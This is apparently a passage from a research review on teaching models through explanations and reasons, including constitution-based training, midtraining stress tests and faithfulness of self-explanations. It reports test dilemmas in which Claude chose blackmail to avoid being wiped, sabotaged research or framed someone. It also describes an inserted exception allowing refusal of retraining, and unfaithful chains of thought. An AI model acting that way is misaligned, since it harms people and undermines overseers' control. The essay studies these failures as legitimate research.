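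Explanations written by people would be a harder test because they vary in both wording and reasons, while the templates named the same feature every time in nearly the same words. Lampinen and colleagues also ran each condition only three times. They too measured choices rather than internal representations, and a model can use the intended feature without representing it as a person does. Still, together with the drawing programs of Kumar and colleagues, the experiment suggests that the content of an explanation matters more than whether a person wrote it.

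### Similarity judgements as a more direct route

To build a representation that places things people consider similar close together, researchers can ask people directly which things are similar. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) started with an existing dataset in which people saw three pictures and picked the odd one out. They adjusted a large vision model until it predicted these choices with 61.7% accuracy, close to the 66.7% maximum possible given how often people disagree. They then used this model to generate judgements for a huge number of new triplets, and fine-tuned other networks on those judgements.

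They tested the networks on new triplets that people had judged. Chance is 33%, and the figures are ranges across networks.

| Triplets | Before | After | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| From within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |

The networks could exceed the agreement among people because the researchers scored them against the majority's answer. The networks' uncertainty also became more human-like. On triplets from broadly different categories, its correlations with how long people took to answer were between −0.01 and 0.18 before training and about 0.5 afterwards.

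Training rearranged the representations in the way people's judgements would suggest. One network had placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds, and training moved the lizards towards other animals. Accuracy from a single example of each class also improved in 32 of 40 comparisons, and accuracy on photographs chosen because they fool networks rose by up to 9.5 points.

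This evidence of changed representations is much stronger than any available for explanations, partly because the training signal directly specifies which things are alike. The model doesn't have to learn this indirectly from words or marked regions. The signal is also easier to collect. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) likewise fits a model's expectations directly to people's judgements, without asking anyone to put them into words.

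However, methods based directly on human similarity judgements don't always make models behave more like people. Demircan and colleagues also tested two earlier methods of this kind, one of them by Muttenthaler and several of the same researchers, and neither predicted people's choices consistently better than ordinary networks.

Similarity judgements also leave out the reasons. Someone who picks the fern as the odd one out doesn't say whether they chose it because it's a plant or because it has no legs. The pneumonia model could not learn from any set of such choices that asthmatic patients survived because of intensive care, whereas a written explanation can state this in a sentence. The two kinds of training therefore suit different problems.

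### Language models

With language models, it is especially easy to confuse human-like text with human-like representations. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) compared people's explanations with a language model's, before and after the model was fine-tuned on human judgement. After fine-tuning, the two were almost identical on average, with a similarity between 0.99 and 1 for every scenario. The researchers calculated this similarity by passing the finished texts through a separate Google model, so they compared what the fine-tuned model wrote, not its internal representations. Averaging many texts about one scenario also hides differences between individual explanations.

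In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), models' judgements of sentences agreed fairly well with people's on the surface, but much less under representational similarity analysis, which compares their structure. In *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), by contrast, even small language models' representations of words fitted people's similarity judgements very well. Models that had been instruction-tuned, or trained to follow requests, generally fitted better than those that had not. Instruction tuning uses many kinds of text, so it isn't clear that explanations caused the better fit.

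Studies of longer reasoning are no more conclusive. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) finds that extended reasoning moves models towards people's strategies for drawing inferences, but it infers those strategies from behaviour. In a preliminary analysis, *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (2026) finds that representations from the end of a model's reasoning matched the brain activity of people playing games less well than those from its final answer, though both correlations were tiny (0.012 and 0.031). *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a small model on another model's reasoning weakened a pattern of internal activity that the researchers associate with reasoning, but it doesn't compare the pattern with people's.

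Asking for an explanation can also change the answer it is meant to explain. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had three models answer survey questions about affordable housing near a respondent's home. The models gave only a choice, a choice followed by an explanation, or an explanation followed by a choice. The table shows how often the choice differed from the one given without an explanation, and the result of a similarity analysis.

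| Model | Choice differed: explanation after | Choice differed: explanation before | Similarity estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% | −0.29 (−0.63 to 0.00) |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% | 0.00 (−0.11 to 0.17) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% | 0.17 (−0.17 to 0.40) |

When the explanation came after the choice, it couldn't have influenced that choice, so the left-hand figures roughly show the effects of random variation between runs and of different instructions. These effects account for most of the change in Phi-4, but writing the explanation first clearly mattered for Qwen and Gemma.

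Cai and colleagues tested whether the models' representations of four distances, from an eighth of a mile to 50 miles, followed the real distances more closely in questions about housing than in plain mentions of distance. The similarity estimates are inconclusive, since every interval includes zero and four distances make only six pairs. Even a clear result wouldn't have shown whether the representations were human-like, because the analysis compared the models with physical distance and not with people.

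*Decodable but Not Faithful* describes an attempt to build the right information into an explanation's representation. A model read a piece of computer code, wrote an explanation of it and then stated facts about it, such as how its running time grows with the size of the input. A simple classifier, much like a probe, read the model's internal representation of the explanation and had to predict the correct facts. Ananthula and Kumarappan added the classifier's errors to the model's loss:

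$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{facts}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{classifier}}$$

The classifier's average score over 12 kinds of fact was 98.6% with this training and 28.6% without it. The model stated the facts correctly, but its explanations were wrong. For a program that sorts a list, it listed the right running time among the facts but gave the explanation "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass." In another run, with the language model GPT-2, only about 18% of the explanations examined gave the correct running time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

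The wrong explanations were expected, because Ananthula and Kumarappan had deliberately trained GPT-2 on explanations that didn't match the code. But putting the right facts into the representation did nothing to correct the text. Making the classifier's errors count up to 10,000 times as much didn't help either, because almost no error was left after one pass through the training data.

In a simpler task with artificial data, swapping the representations did change the facts the model stated, in 73% to 89% of cases, compared with 31% for a model without the extra training. So a representation can hold the right information, and even influence one output, while the accompanying explanation describes something else.

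## Do large language models behave better when taught the reasons for good conduct?

In most of the experiments so far, each explanation gave the reason for one answer. Developers of large language models now also use reasons to shape a model's general conduct, such as whether it deceives people. Nobody could write an explanation for every situation a model might face, so people write general principles with the reasons for them, and language models turn these into millions of words of training text.

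Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models sets out how they should act and why. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and minimising harm. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The company is exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully live up to the new version.

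### People write the principles and models write the examples

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses Claude to produce documents about the constitution. Claude first lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. It splits each type into subtypes and writes several documents for each. A fresh copy of Claude then reviews and rewrites every document, and the researchers keep those that score well for consistency with the constitution. One collection made this way had more than 300 million tokens (words or parts of words).

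The reasons still come from people, and the model still learns them together with the conduct they support, but no person explains the individual examples. When a crowd worker marked "track" and "yard", the marks were at least that person's reason for that label. Here Claude works out how a principle applies to each case, and its reading may differ from what the principle's writers meant. A constitution also describes how a company wants its model to behave, not how people decide, so a model that followed it perfectly would not necessarily reason as people do.

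*Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (Lundqvist, 2026) gives a small example of what can go wrong. Lundqvist asked Claude Opus 5.5 to help create documents that would make it seem natural for an AI to accept correction by people, even in extreme cases. Claude added an exception to the writing instructions that allowed a model to decline to carry out "with its own hands" a change it finds abhorrent. The model trained on these documents never consented to objectionable retraining, although the same method had taught it other unintuitive beliefs. Lundqvist calls this evidence highly anecdotal, and the exception may not have caused the failure. Lundqvist learned of the exception only by pressing Claude about the results.

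### Demonstrations with more and less ethical reasoning

Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 on three fictional dilemmas in which an AI can reach its goal by misbehaving. In one, an AI whose goal is to serve American interests reads in a company's emails that a man is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. In one response, Claude called blackmail an "ethical gray area" but chose it anyway, reasoning that it couldn't serve American interests if it no longer existed. In the other two dilemmas, the AI could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude misbehaved 22% of the time on average across the three.

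The researchers first tried training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which Claude behaved well, selected from its responses to thousands of similar dilemmas. This reduced the misconduct rate only to 15%.

Next, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions and generated new responses. The most successful instructions told it to think carefully about AI's role in the world, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The researchers deleted the instructions before training so that the model would learn to respond this way without them. The new responses discussed ethics and values more, and training on them cut misconduct to about 3%.

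The most efficient dataset didn't put the AI in a dilemma at all. In it, a *user* faces the dilemma and asks Claude for advice. For example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act more often without human approval. Claude declines to recommend a threshold, explains why people who know the grid should choose it, and suggests ways to speed up approval instead. Claude wrote these conversations in four main steps:

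1. It divided the constitution into sections and invented difficult situations for them.
2. It wrote the user's message, then reviewed and improved it.
3. It wrote a response, under instructions to follow the constitution.
4. It reread the whole conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit that section as well as possible.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct |
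|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Good behaviour in dilemmas (about 30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Good behaviour with more ethical reasoning (about 30 million tokens) | about 3% |
| The same, with more data (about 85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice, without improving the user's message | 2% |
| Advice, without rewriting the response | 19% |

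Training on three million tokens of advice worked as well as training on a set of dilemmas 28 times larger, and the results carried over better to other situations. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misconduct on an older, broader automated audit of Claude's behaviour.

Training a model on dilemmas can improve its test results without improving its conduct elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In situations far from the training data, though, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on the dilemmas.

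### Did the reasons make the difference?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that demonstrations are often not enough and that a model must learn why good conduct makes sense. Their results fit this conclusion but don't separate the effect of reasons from the effect of better responses.

The extra instructions asked for a kind of conduct as well as reflection. In the sample response that Kutasov and colleagues print, the assistant also plans to document the problem, state openly that the criteria for a decision are flawed, and go through proper channels. A model could pick up those habits without learning anything from the reasons. In the sample response written *without* the extra instructions, the assistant still gives an ethical reason, refusing to sabotage a rival system because this "would compromise my integrity". The fall from 15% to 3% is therefore a comparison between training on responses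 with less ethical reasoning and on responses with more, and the responses differ in other ways too. Those with more reasoning may also have been longer. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 conversations in each set and got similar results, but that doesn't correct for the length of the responses.

The 19% result also suggests that reasons alone are not enough. Advice normally comes with reasons, and Claude wrote even the unrevised responses under instructions to follow the constitution, yet training on them reduced misconduct by only three percentage points. Rewriting the responses clearly made them more effective for training, but it could have done so by improving the reasons, the advice itself or both.

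Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation that the user sees. In all these datasets, they switched off Claude's extended thinking, the working it can do before it responds. As with e-SNLI, the model therefore learns to imitate written justifications, which may not show how it decides. But the test measured what the model did, so the fall in misconduct is evidence that its behaviour changed, though it doesn't show that the model acted for the reasons it had learned to give.

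### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution before training them on conversations. A large collection of documents, including stories about AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the constitution doesn't directly mention the test dilemmas. The starting rate was higher here because these models had otherwise received only a little general training on conversations. The advantage from the documents persisted when the researchers then trained a smaller Claude model by reinforcement learning, with rewards for harmless behaviour.

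The stories come closest to teaching a way of thinking, because a narrator can describe how a character weighs up a decision, while a demonstration shows only what the character does. Adding about 12,000 stories reduced the rate of misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in ordinary but difficult conversations.

The stories may have worked for another reason, though. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude misbehaved partly because it treated the dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and acted like an AI in science fiction. In one test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude. Stories about well-behaved AIs could correct Claude's expectation of how an AI acts without teaching it why anyone should behave well. The researchers say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have been enough.

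Models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had partly absorbed its content rather than just memorised it. This is weak evidence, because training on more documents could separately improve recall and reduce blackmail. The models also answered questions about what "Claude" thinks differently from questions about what "you" think.

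### Rules for a fictional shipping office

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable this kind of training is. Midtraining means training on such documents after a model has learned to predict ordinary text but before it learns to follow instructions. The researchers invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages, so the models could not already know the rules.

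One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if it has enough skill, has completed fewer than three voyages that week and has any specialty the voyage requires. The voyage goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year, and three further rules settle ties. Another set of documents described clerks who maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

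After midtraining and some general instruction training, each model learned the task from 8,192 examples in which both policies pick the same crew. In one example, Kest is the only crew skilled enough for the voyage and also the cheapest, at 405 coins against 510 for the next cheapest. The correct response is a single line naming Kest, without a reason.

The researchers then gave the models voyages on which the two policies conflict. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, chose the charter's crew. The models in the first and last columns had trained on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks.

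| Fine-tuning examples | Charter documents | Unrelated documents | Profit documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fit both policies | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 2% favour profit | 13% | 5% | 0% |
| 2% favour the charter | 92% | 77% | 38% |
| All favour the charter | 98% | 98% | 92% |

When all the examples fitted both policies, the documents largely determined which one the model followed. But when the researchers replaced 164 examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit, charter-following fell from 90% to 13%. Using about five times as many charter documents raised it only to 17%.

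In conversation, the 90% model and the 13% model showed about the same knowledge of the charter and were about equally likely to endorse following rules over making a profit. In a related experiment, a model trained by reinforcement learning sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew. Asking a model about its principles is therefore a poor test of whether it will follow them.

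The documents' effect was less fragile than the 2% figure suggests. The other 98% of the examples fitted both policies, so all the examples that could show the model which one to follow favoured profit. A new clerk who had read the charter and then saw the office ignore it whenever it cost money might also conclude that nobody took it seriously. But Baines and colleagues also tried a mixture in which 10% of the examples favoured the charter and 10% favoured profit. With the examples evenly split, the documents could have determined which policy the model followed, yet they lost most of their effect.

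Examples that fit several principles are a problem for written guidance too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that more than one consideration leads to the same answer. These examples therefore don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

### Rules that the examples never used

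In another experiment, all the fine-tuning examples followed the charter, but none depended on two of its seven rules for choosing a crew. These were the weekly limit on voyages and a tie-break in favour of crews with more deferrals. The models followed the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, even without training on charter documents. On voyages that depended on the other two rules, GLM-4.5-Air chose the right crew 53% of the time after training on charter documents and 19% after training on unrelated ones. For Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%.

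Even these gains depended partly on demonstrations, because about half of the charter documents worked through a specific case. When Baines and colleagues replaced the worked cases for the two rules with general descriptions, the gains shrank in both models. They also trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on charter documents that described the rules but had no worked cases for any of them, then fine-tuned it on examples that fitted both policies. This model followed the charter 37% of the time, compared with 65% when the documents included worked cases and 22% with no charter documents.

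Baines and colleagues found similar results with a second invented world. They wrote documents about "Python 4", a fictional programming language with rules such as ending every line with two semicolons, then fine-tuned models on programs that used only some of the rules. The largest model's use of the *other* rules fell from 75% before fine-tuning to 50% after. The programs didn't contradict those rules, but training without them seems to have made the model less likely to use them.

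Baines and colleagues ran most of these experiments only once per condition, and choosing crews is far simpler than behaving well in general. They also warn that their methods may not represent those of leading AI companies, which they expect to be more effective.

### Where the two sets of results disagree

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two teams tested different things. Baines and colleagues mostly tested descriptions of rules rather than reasons for them. Some of their documents mention a purpose, such as making assignments easy to audit, but the clerks' stated motive is just to apply the charter exactly. The fine-tuning examples gave no reasons. So the experiments show that describing a rule often isn't enough to make a model follow it, which is compatible with the claim that reasons help.

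They also differ in what the models had to work out. Claude had surely learned from ordinary text that blackmail is wrong and had to apply this in an unfamiliar situation, but GLM-4.5-Air could not have known from ordinary text that a crew with more deferrals should go first. Learning to act on a familiar principle in new situations is probably easier than learning from a description to act on an arbitrary rule.

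The largest difference may be in the training that followed the documents. Kutasov and colleagues rewarded harmless behaviour, which supported the constitution, whereas Baines and colleagues used examples that were neutral towards the charter or contradicted it. This could explain why the effect of the documents survived reinforcement learning in the first study and nearly disappeared in the second. When Baines and colleagues rewarded a model for assignments that fitted both policies, without letting it reason first, the charter documents raised charter-following by only about 8 points. Real training probably contains some conflicts, such as rewards for finishing a task by improper means. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit such rewards.

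One experiment in the appendix to *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* comes closer to the conditions at Anthropic. Baines and colleagues repeated earlier work by Chloe Li and colleagues, which trained a model on documents about a set of principles and then on nearly 10,000 examples of good conduct that include a chain of thought. The test used dilemmas like those Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude. When none of the examples showed the opposite conduct, Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved 6% of the time if it had trained on the documents and 44% if it had not. When 2% of the examples did, these rates rose to 31% and 65%. When 20% did, even the model trained on the documents misbehaved as often as the original model (67%). A newer model, Qwen3-32B, was more resistant. The documents gave only partial protection, even though most of the examples showed good conduct.

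Evidence from inside Anthropic is also mixed. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement rather than a test of teaching reasons. But Lindsey is a researcher at Anthropic, whose methods Baines and colleagues could not see, so the judgement makes it less likely that better methods at such companies have already solved the problem.

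### An experiment that could decide

Reasons could help in the shipping office by clarifying ambiguous examples. The answer "Kest" fits both policies, but "Kest, because no other crew has the skill" shows which one the choice was based on. Lampinen and colleagues saw this effect when agents that learned to explain their choices by shape also began to choose by shape. Baines and colleagues tried something similar by adding phrases such as "Registry precedence preserved" to the answers, with little effect. However, these phrases only named a rule or the charter and didn't explain why the chosen crew came first.

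A better test would use the same choices in three sets of fine-tuning examples. One set would give only the choice, another would add the reason for it, and the third would add text of the same length without a reason. Researchers would then replace 2% of each set with the same conflicting examples and test the resulting models on rules and situations left out of the fine-tuning. They should also repeat the test with ethical dilemmas, where a model has already learned something about right and wrong.

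If charter-following stayed near 90% with reasons and fell towards 13% without them, that would strongly support Kutasov and colleagues' view that reasons teach a model something demonstrations can't. If it fell equally in all three sets, it would be more likely that the advice data succeeded because its responses were better and later training didn't contradict them. The conflicting examples should also come in versions with and without reasons, because a model might learn just as much from a good argument for choosing the cheapest crew.

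## Can a model be trained to explain its own behaviour truthfully?

A model that has learned good reasons from people may still act for different reasons. To train it to report its actual reasons, researchers need text that depends on what the model did, and a person explaining the right answer can't supply that. Several teams now get this text by changing the input and recording whether the model's answer changes.

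Suppose a question asks which planet is closest to the sun, with A for Venus and B for Mercury, and the prompt ends with "Hint: A". The researchers ask the model the question with and without the hint. The table shows three possible results and the explanation each kind of training would teach.

| Answer with the hint | Answer without it | Human-written target | Behavioural target |
|---|---|---|---|
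| A | B | Mercury has the smallest orbit. | Without the hint, my answer would change to B. |
| B | B | Mercury has the smallest orbit. | Without the hint, my answer would still be B. |
| A | A | Mercury has the smallest orbit. | Without the hint, my answer would still be A. |

Unlike the human-written target, the behavioural target differs from model to model, and it can become false if training changes the model's answers. It also rules out explanations that wrongly say a hint changed the answer. For example, a model that would have chosen Venus anyway shouldn't say it did so because of the hint.

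Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a simple reward for reinforcement learning. They inserted a word into a question, or added a user's opinion about the answer, and checked whether the model's answer changed. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says that Jordan wants to be helpful. If the word "secretly" is added before "stays late", the model might say instead that Jordan wants to take credit, and a faithful explanation should then mention the secrecy. An explanation earned the reward if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that hadn't.

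The correlation between whether an inserted word influenced the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. A model that always mentioned the insertion, or never did, would score zero. Cheah and colleagues also trained models only to say "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to do this, but their explanations still left the insertion out, so detecting an influence and disclosing it seem to be separate skills. For the rewarded models, training on inserted words carried over to users' opinions only weakly in Llama (a correlation of 0.18) and not in Qwen. Their explanations also became shorter, and nobody checked whether people still found them convincing.

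### Rewarding explanations that help predict the model

Mayne and colleagues had suggested using simulatability as a training reward. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, do this in five steps:

1. Take a question with two answer options and add a cue, such as a professor's opinion. Pair it with the same question without the cue.
2. Run the model on both versions and record its chain of thought and its answers.
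3. Show another language model, the simulator, the question with the cue and the model's chain of thought and answer. The simulator predicts what the model answered without the cue. If it is right, the chain of thought counts as faithful.
4. Have an untrained copy of the model rewrite each unfaithful chain of thought so that it states the cue's influence. Keep a rewrite only if the simulator now predicts correctly, and give up after ten attempts.
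5. Train the model on the results, then repeat from step 2 for up to six rounds.

Leaving out a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable, the loss for one example is

$$L = -R\,\log p(c^+) - 0.4\,R\,\log\big(1 - p(c^-)\big)$$

*c*⁺ is a faithful chain of thought with its answer, *c*⁻ is an unfaithful one, and *p* is the probability the model gives to each. The loss falls as faithful text becomes more probable and unfaithful text less probable. Hase and Potts set the weight *R* to 5 if seeing the chain of thought changed whether the simulator was right. The model still learns to imitate text, as in e-SNLI, but its own behaviour determines which texts it imitates.

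Hase and Potts score the result by taking the square root of the product of two rates: how often the simulator detects a cue that changed the answer, and how often it correctly rules out one that didn't. A simulator that gets 80% on both scores 80. Training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, raised this score by about 35 points on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and by at least 31 points on each of four other datasets. On SNLI, the simulator detected 12% of the influential cues before training and 87% after it, with false alarms below 3%, so the model had not simply learned to cite every cue. Instructions worked much less well than training. For the largest Qwen model tested, describing the test in the prompt added 11 points, while training added 36.

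Rewriting also did better than reinforcement learning alone, scoring 81% compared with about 67% on cues that were not in the training data. Reinforcement learning lengthened the average chain of thought from 137 words to 187, while rewriting left it about the same.

The gains were much smaller on general questions. For these, a language model wrote a related question, for example by changing "most" to "least", and the simulator had to predict the answer. Training raised the simulator's accuracy by about 2 points, and not all of this came from better explanations. On SNLI, the advantage of reading the chain of thought over seeing only the answer grew from 1.5 points to 2.4, and on one set of ethical questions it grew from 1.5 to 3. On two other datasets, the model's answers became easier to predict even without the chain of thought. On MMLU there was no gain.

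A further experiment by Hase and Potts suggests why. In the main experiments, the model could see the cue. In this one, they put the cue only in the second question, so the model had to describe in advance how it would respond to a cue it had not seen. An explanation can't cover every change somebody might make to a question, so the model could only guess which cue to discuss.

Training also did little for cues *against* an answer, such as a comment that marks one option as incorrect. For a large Qwen model, the score rose from 34% to 72% on cues for an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on cues against one. The model learned the training examples perfectly but still did badly on new questions. Hase and Potts point to language models' known difficulties with negation. The method seems to have taught the model to report particular kinds of influence rather than influences in general.

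### Keeping the model's behaviour stable

Researchers usually collect behavioural labels before training, but training a model on explanations can change how it answers, which makes the labels out of date. Cheah and colleagues warn that their scores may have risen partly because the models' decisions moved towards the old labels.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, kept the old labels but added a penalty for changes in behaviour:

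$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda\,\text{KL}(\text{original answers},\ \text{current answers})$$

The first term is the usual loss for imitating text, here sentences such as "the response would change to B". The second is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and current models' answer probabilities. On questions with hints, Qwen3-8B kept its original answers, both with and without the hint, in about 86% of cases during training with the penalty and 54% during training without it.

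The remaining changes in behaviour made it possible to test whether the explanations followed the model's current behaviour or the old labels. Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, and the trained model answers B both times. The old label, that removing the hint would change the answer, is now wrong, and a truthful explanation would contradict it. Where the old labels and current behaviour disagreed, the explanations matched current behaviour in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for moral judgements of Reddit posts (with or without an instruction introducing the post), and 63% for requests that the model might refuse depending on the user's stated role. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old labels better.

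Imitation does not easily explain this, because no training sentence described the new behaviour. Guo and colleagues also checked whether the new behaviour was just easier to explain. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen on labels from the changed model. The copy explained the changed model correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the changed model itself.

The labels could also come from a different model. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on labels from Llama, which agreed with Qwen's own in only 53% of cases. Qwen's explanations still matched its own behaviour better than they matched Llama's, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. But when the researchers replaced some labels with random wrong ones, the effect disappeared unless about 70% of the labels were correct. These two results are hard to reconcile, and Guo and colleagues say their account of when the effect arises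 is incomplete.

### Whether the answer and the explanation share a computation

Activation patching is a way to find out which of a model's internal numbers affect its output. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) illustrates it with the prompt "Paris is the capital of", which a model completes with "France". Researchers run the model on "Rome is the capital of" and save the numbers it computes for "Rome" at some layer. Then they run it on the Paris prompt again and replace the numbers for "Paris" at that layer with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Italy", the numbers at that position and layer help determine the answer.

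Guo and colleagues took pairs of questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to one question but not to the other. They copied numbers from one question to the other, place by place. They did this once when the model was answering and once when it was explaining how its answer would change. For each place, they calculated

$$\text{effect} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{target}}}{s_{\text{source}} - s_{\text{target}}}$$

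where *s* is the score the model gives to an output before it converts scores into probabilities. The source is the question that supplied the numbers, and the target is the one that received them. If the score is 6 for the source, 2 for the target and 5 after patching, the effect is 3/4. Zero means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully reproduced the source's output.

If the explanation uses the same computation as the answer, patches that strongly affect one should strongly affect the other. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89 for the model trained with the penalty and 0.53 for the model trained without it. Both prompts contain the whole question, so patching some places will affect both outputs even if the model computes them separately. The increase from 0.53 to 0.89 is therefore better evidence of a shared computation than the 0.89 alone. It is also stronger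 than the evidence from T5, where researchers hid words or added noise to the input, because patching changes one place inside the network at a time.

Even with a shared computation, the model may not be observing its own reasoning. It may work out its answer again as if the hint were missing and report the result, much as people can predict what they would do by imagining the situation. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection in a strong sense requires a model to represent its own internal states, not just to give an accurate report. They re-examined an experiment in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal numbers. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words, before the network had processed them, did at least as well as the models. A reliable prediction would still be enough for a user who wants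 to know whether a hint mattered.

### Explaining internal features

Li and colleagues also trained models to describe their internal features. A feature is a direction in the model's internal numbers that becomes active on certain inputs. If a feature becomes active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". For the training data, automated methods found the description that best predicted when each feature was active. The model received the feature's numbers in place of a word and learned to write the description.

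Another language model graded descriptions of new features out of 100 by their similarity to reference descriptions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 on its own features. Copying the description of the most similar training feature scored 58.5, and an untrained Llama scored 40.1. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score. Two close relatives described Llama-3.1-8B's features just as well (about 77), while a model from the same family with nearly nine times as many parameters scored 74.1 at best. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar internal numbers rather than from being the same model.

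In two other tasks, a model predicted how patching Qwen3-8B's activations or removing a hint would change its output. The table shows the percentage of predictions that were exactly right.

| Model that explains Qwen3-8B | Effect of patching | Effect of removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to themselves, meaning that they can learn to explain their own computations better than other models can. Strictly speaking, the trained Qwen was explaining Qwen as it was before training, because the labels came from an unchanged copy.

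### Behaviour that nobody planted

Hints make testing easy because researchers know what to remove from the prompt. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for causes that nobody had planted. An AI investigator read models' responses, mostly to prompts from real users, picked out unexpected behaviour and tested possible causes by editing the prompt. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could return. The code called two of its quantities "max" and "min", although "max" was not the largest number it could return. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30.

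In another case, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its chain of thought described the show as a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment also overlooked the effect of position.

Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model on about 37,000 and 40,000 yes-or-no questions, respectively, about whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour. Both models improved on new behaviours, on prompts from a different source, and on hint tests unlike anything in their training. They improved more broadly than the models in the experiments with planted cues. On the new behaviours, they did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had only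 read the conversations.

The experiment found no privileged access. Llama-3.1-8B predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour as well as Qwen did when both were trained on the same data about Qwen, and the same held with the roles swapped. Li and colleagues had found an advantage with the same two model families. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or that it appears only after a model has seen enough data to learn the general patterns in its behaviour. For now, the safest view is that a model can learn to predict its own behaviour well, but that another model might predict it equally well.

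Training on free-form explanations worked much less well than training on yes-or-no questions. When asked why it had agreed with a user's moral opinion, the trained Qwen3-8B cited the opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 82% of those where it hadn't, up from about 1% of both before training. It now sounded candid, but its explanations were hardly more informative about whether the opinion had mattered. The larger model did better, citing the opinion in 61% of the cases where it had mattered and 31% of those where it hadn't. On ordinary conversations, the trained models' explanations helped weak simulators but misled the strongest ones, because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

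Descriptions of internal features did not help explain these behaviours either. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that describe a model's internal activity and had it predict which edits would matter. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.814 without the tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. For one tool, the researchers found descriptions naming the relevant part of the prompt as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

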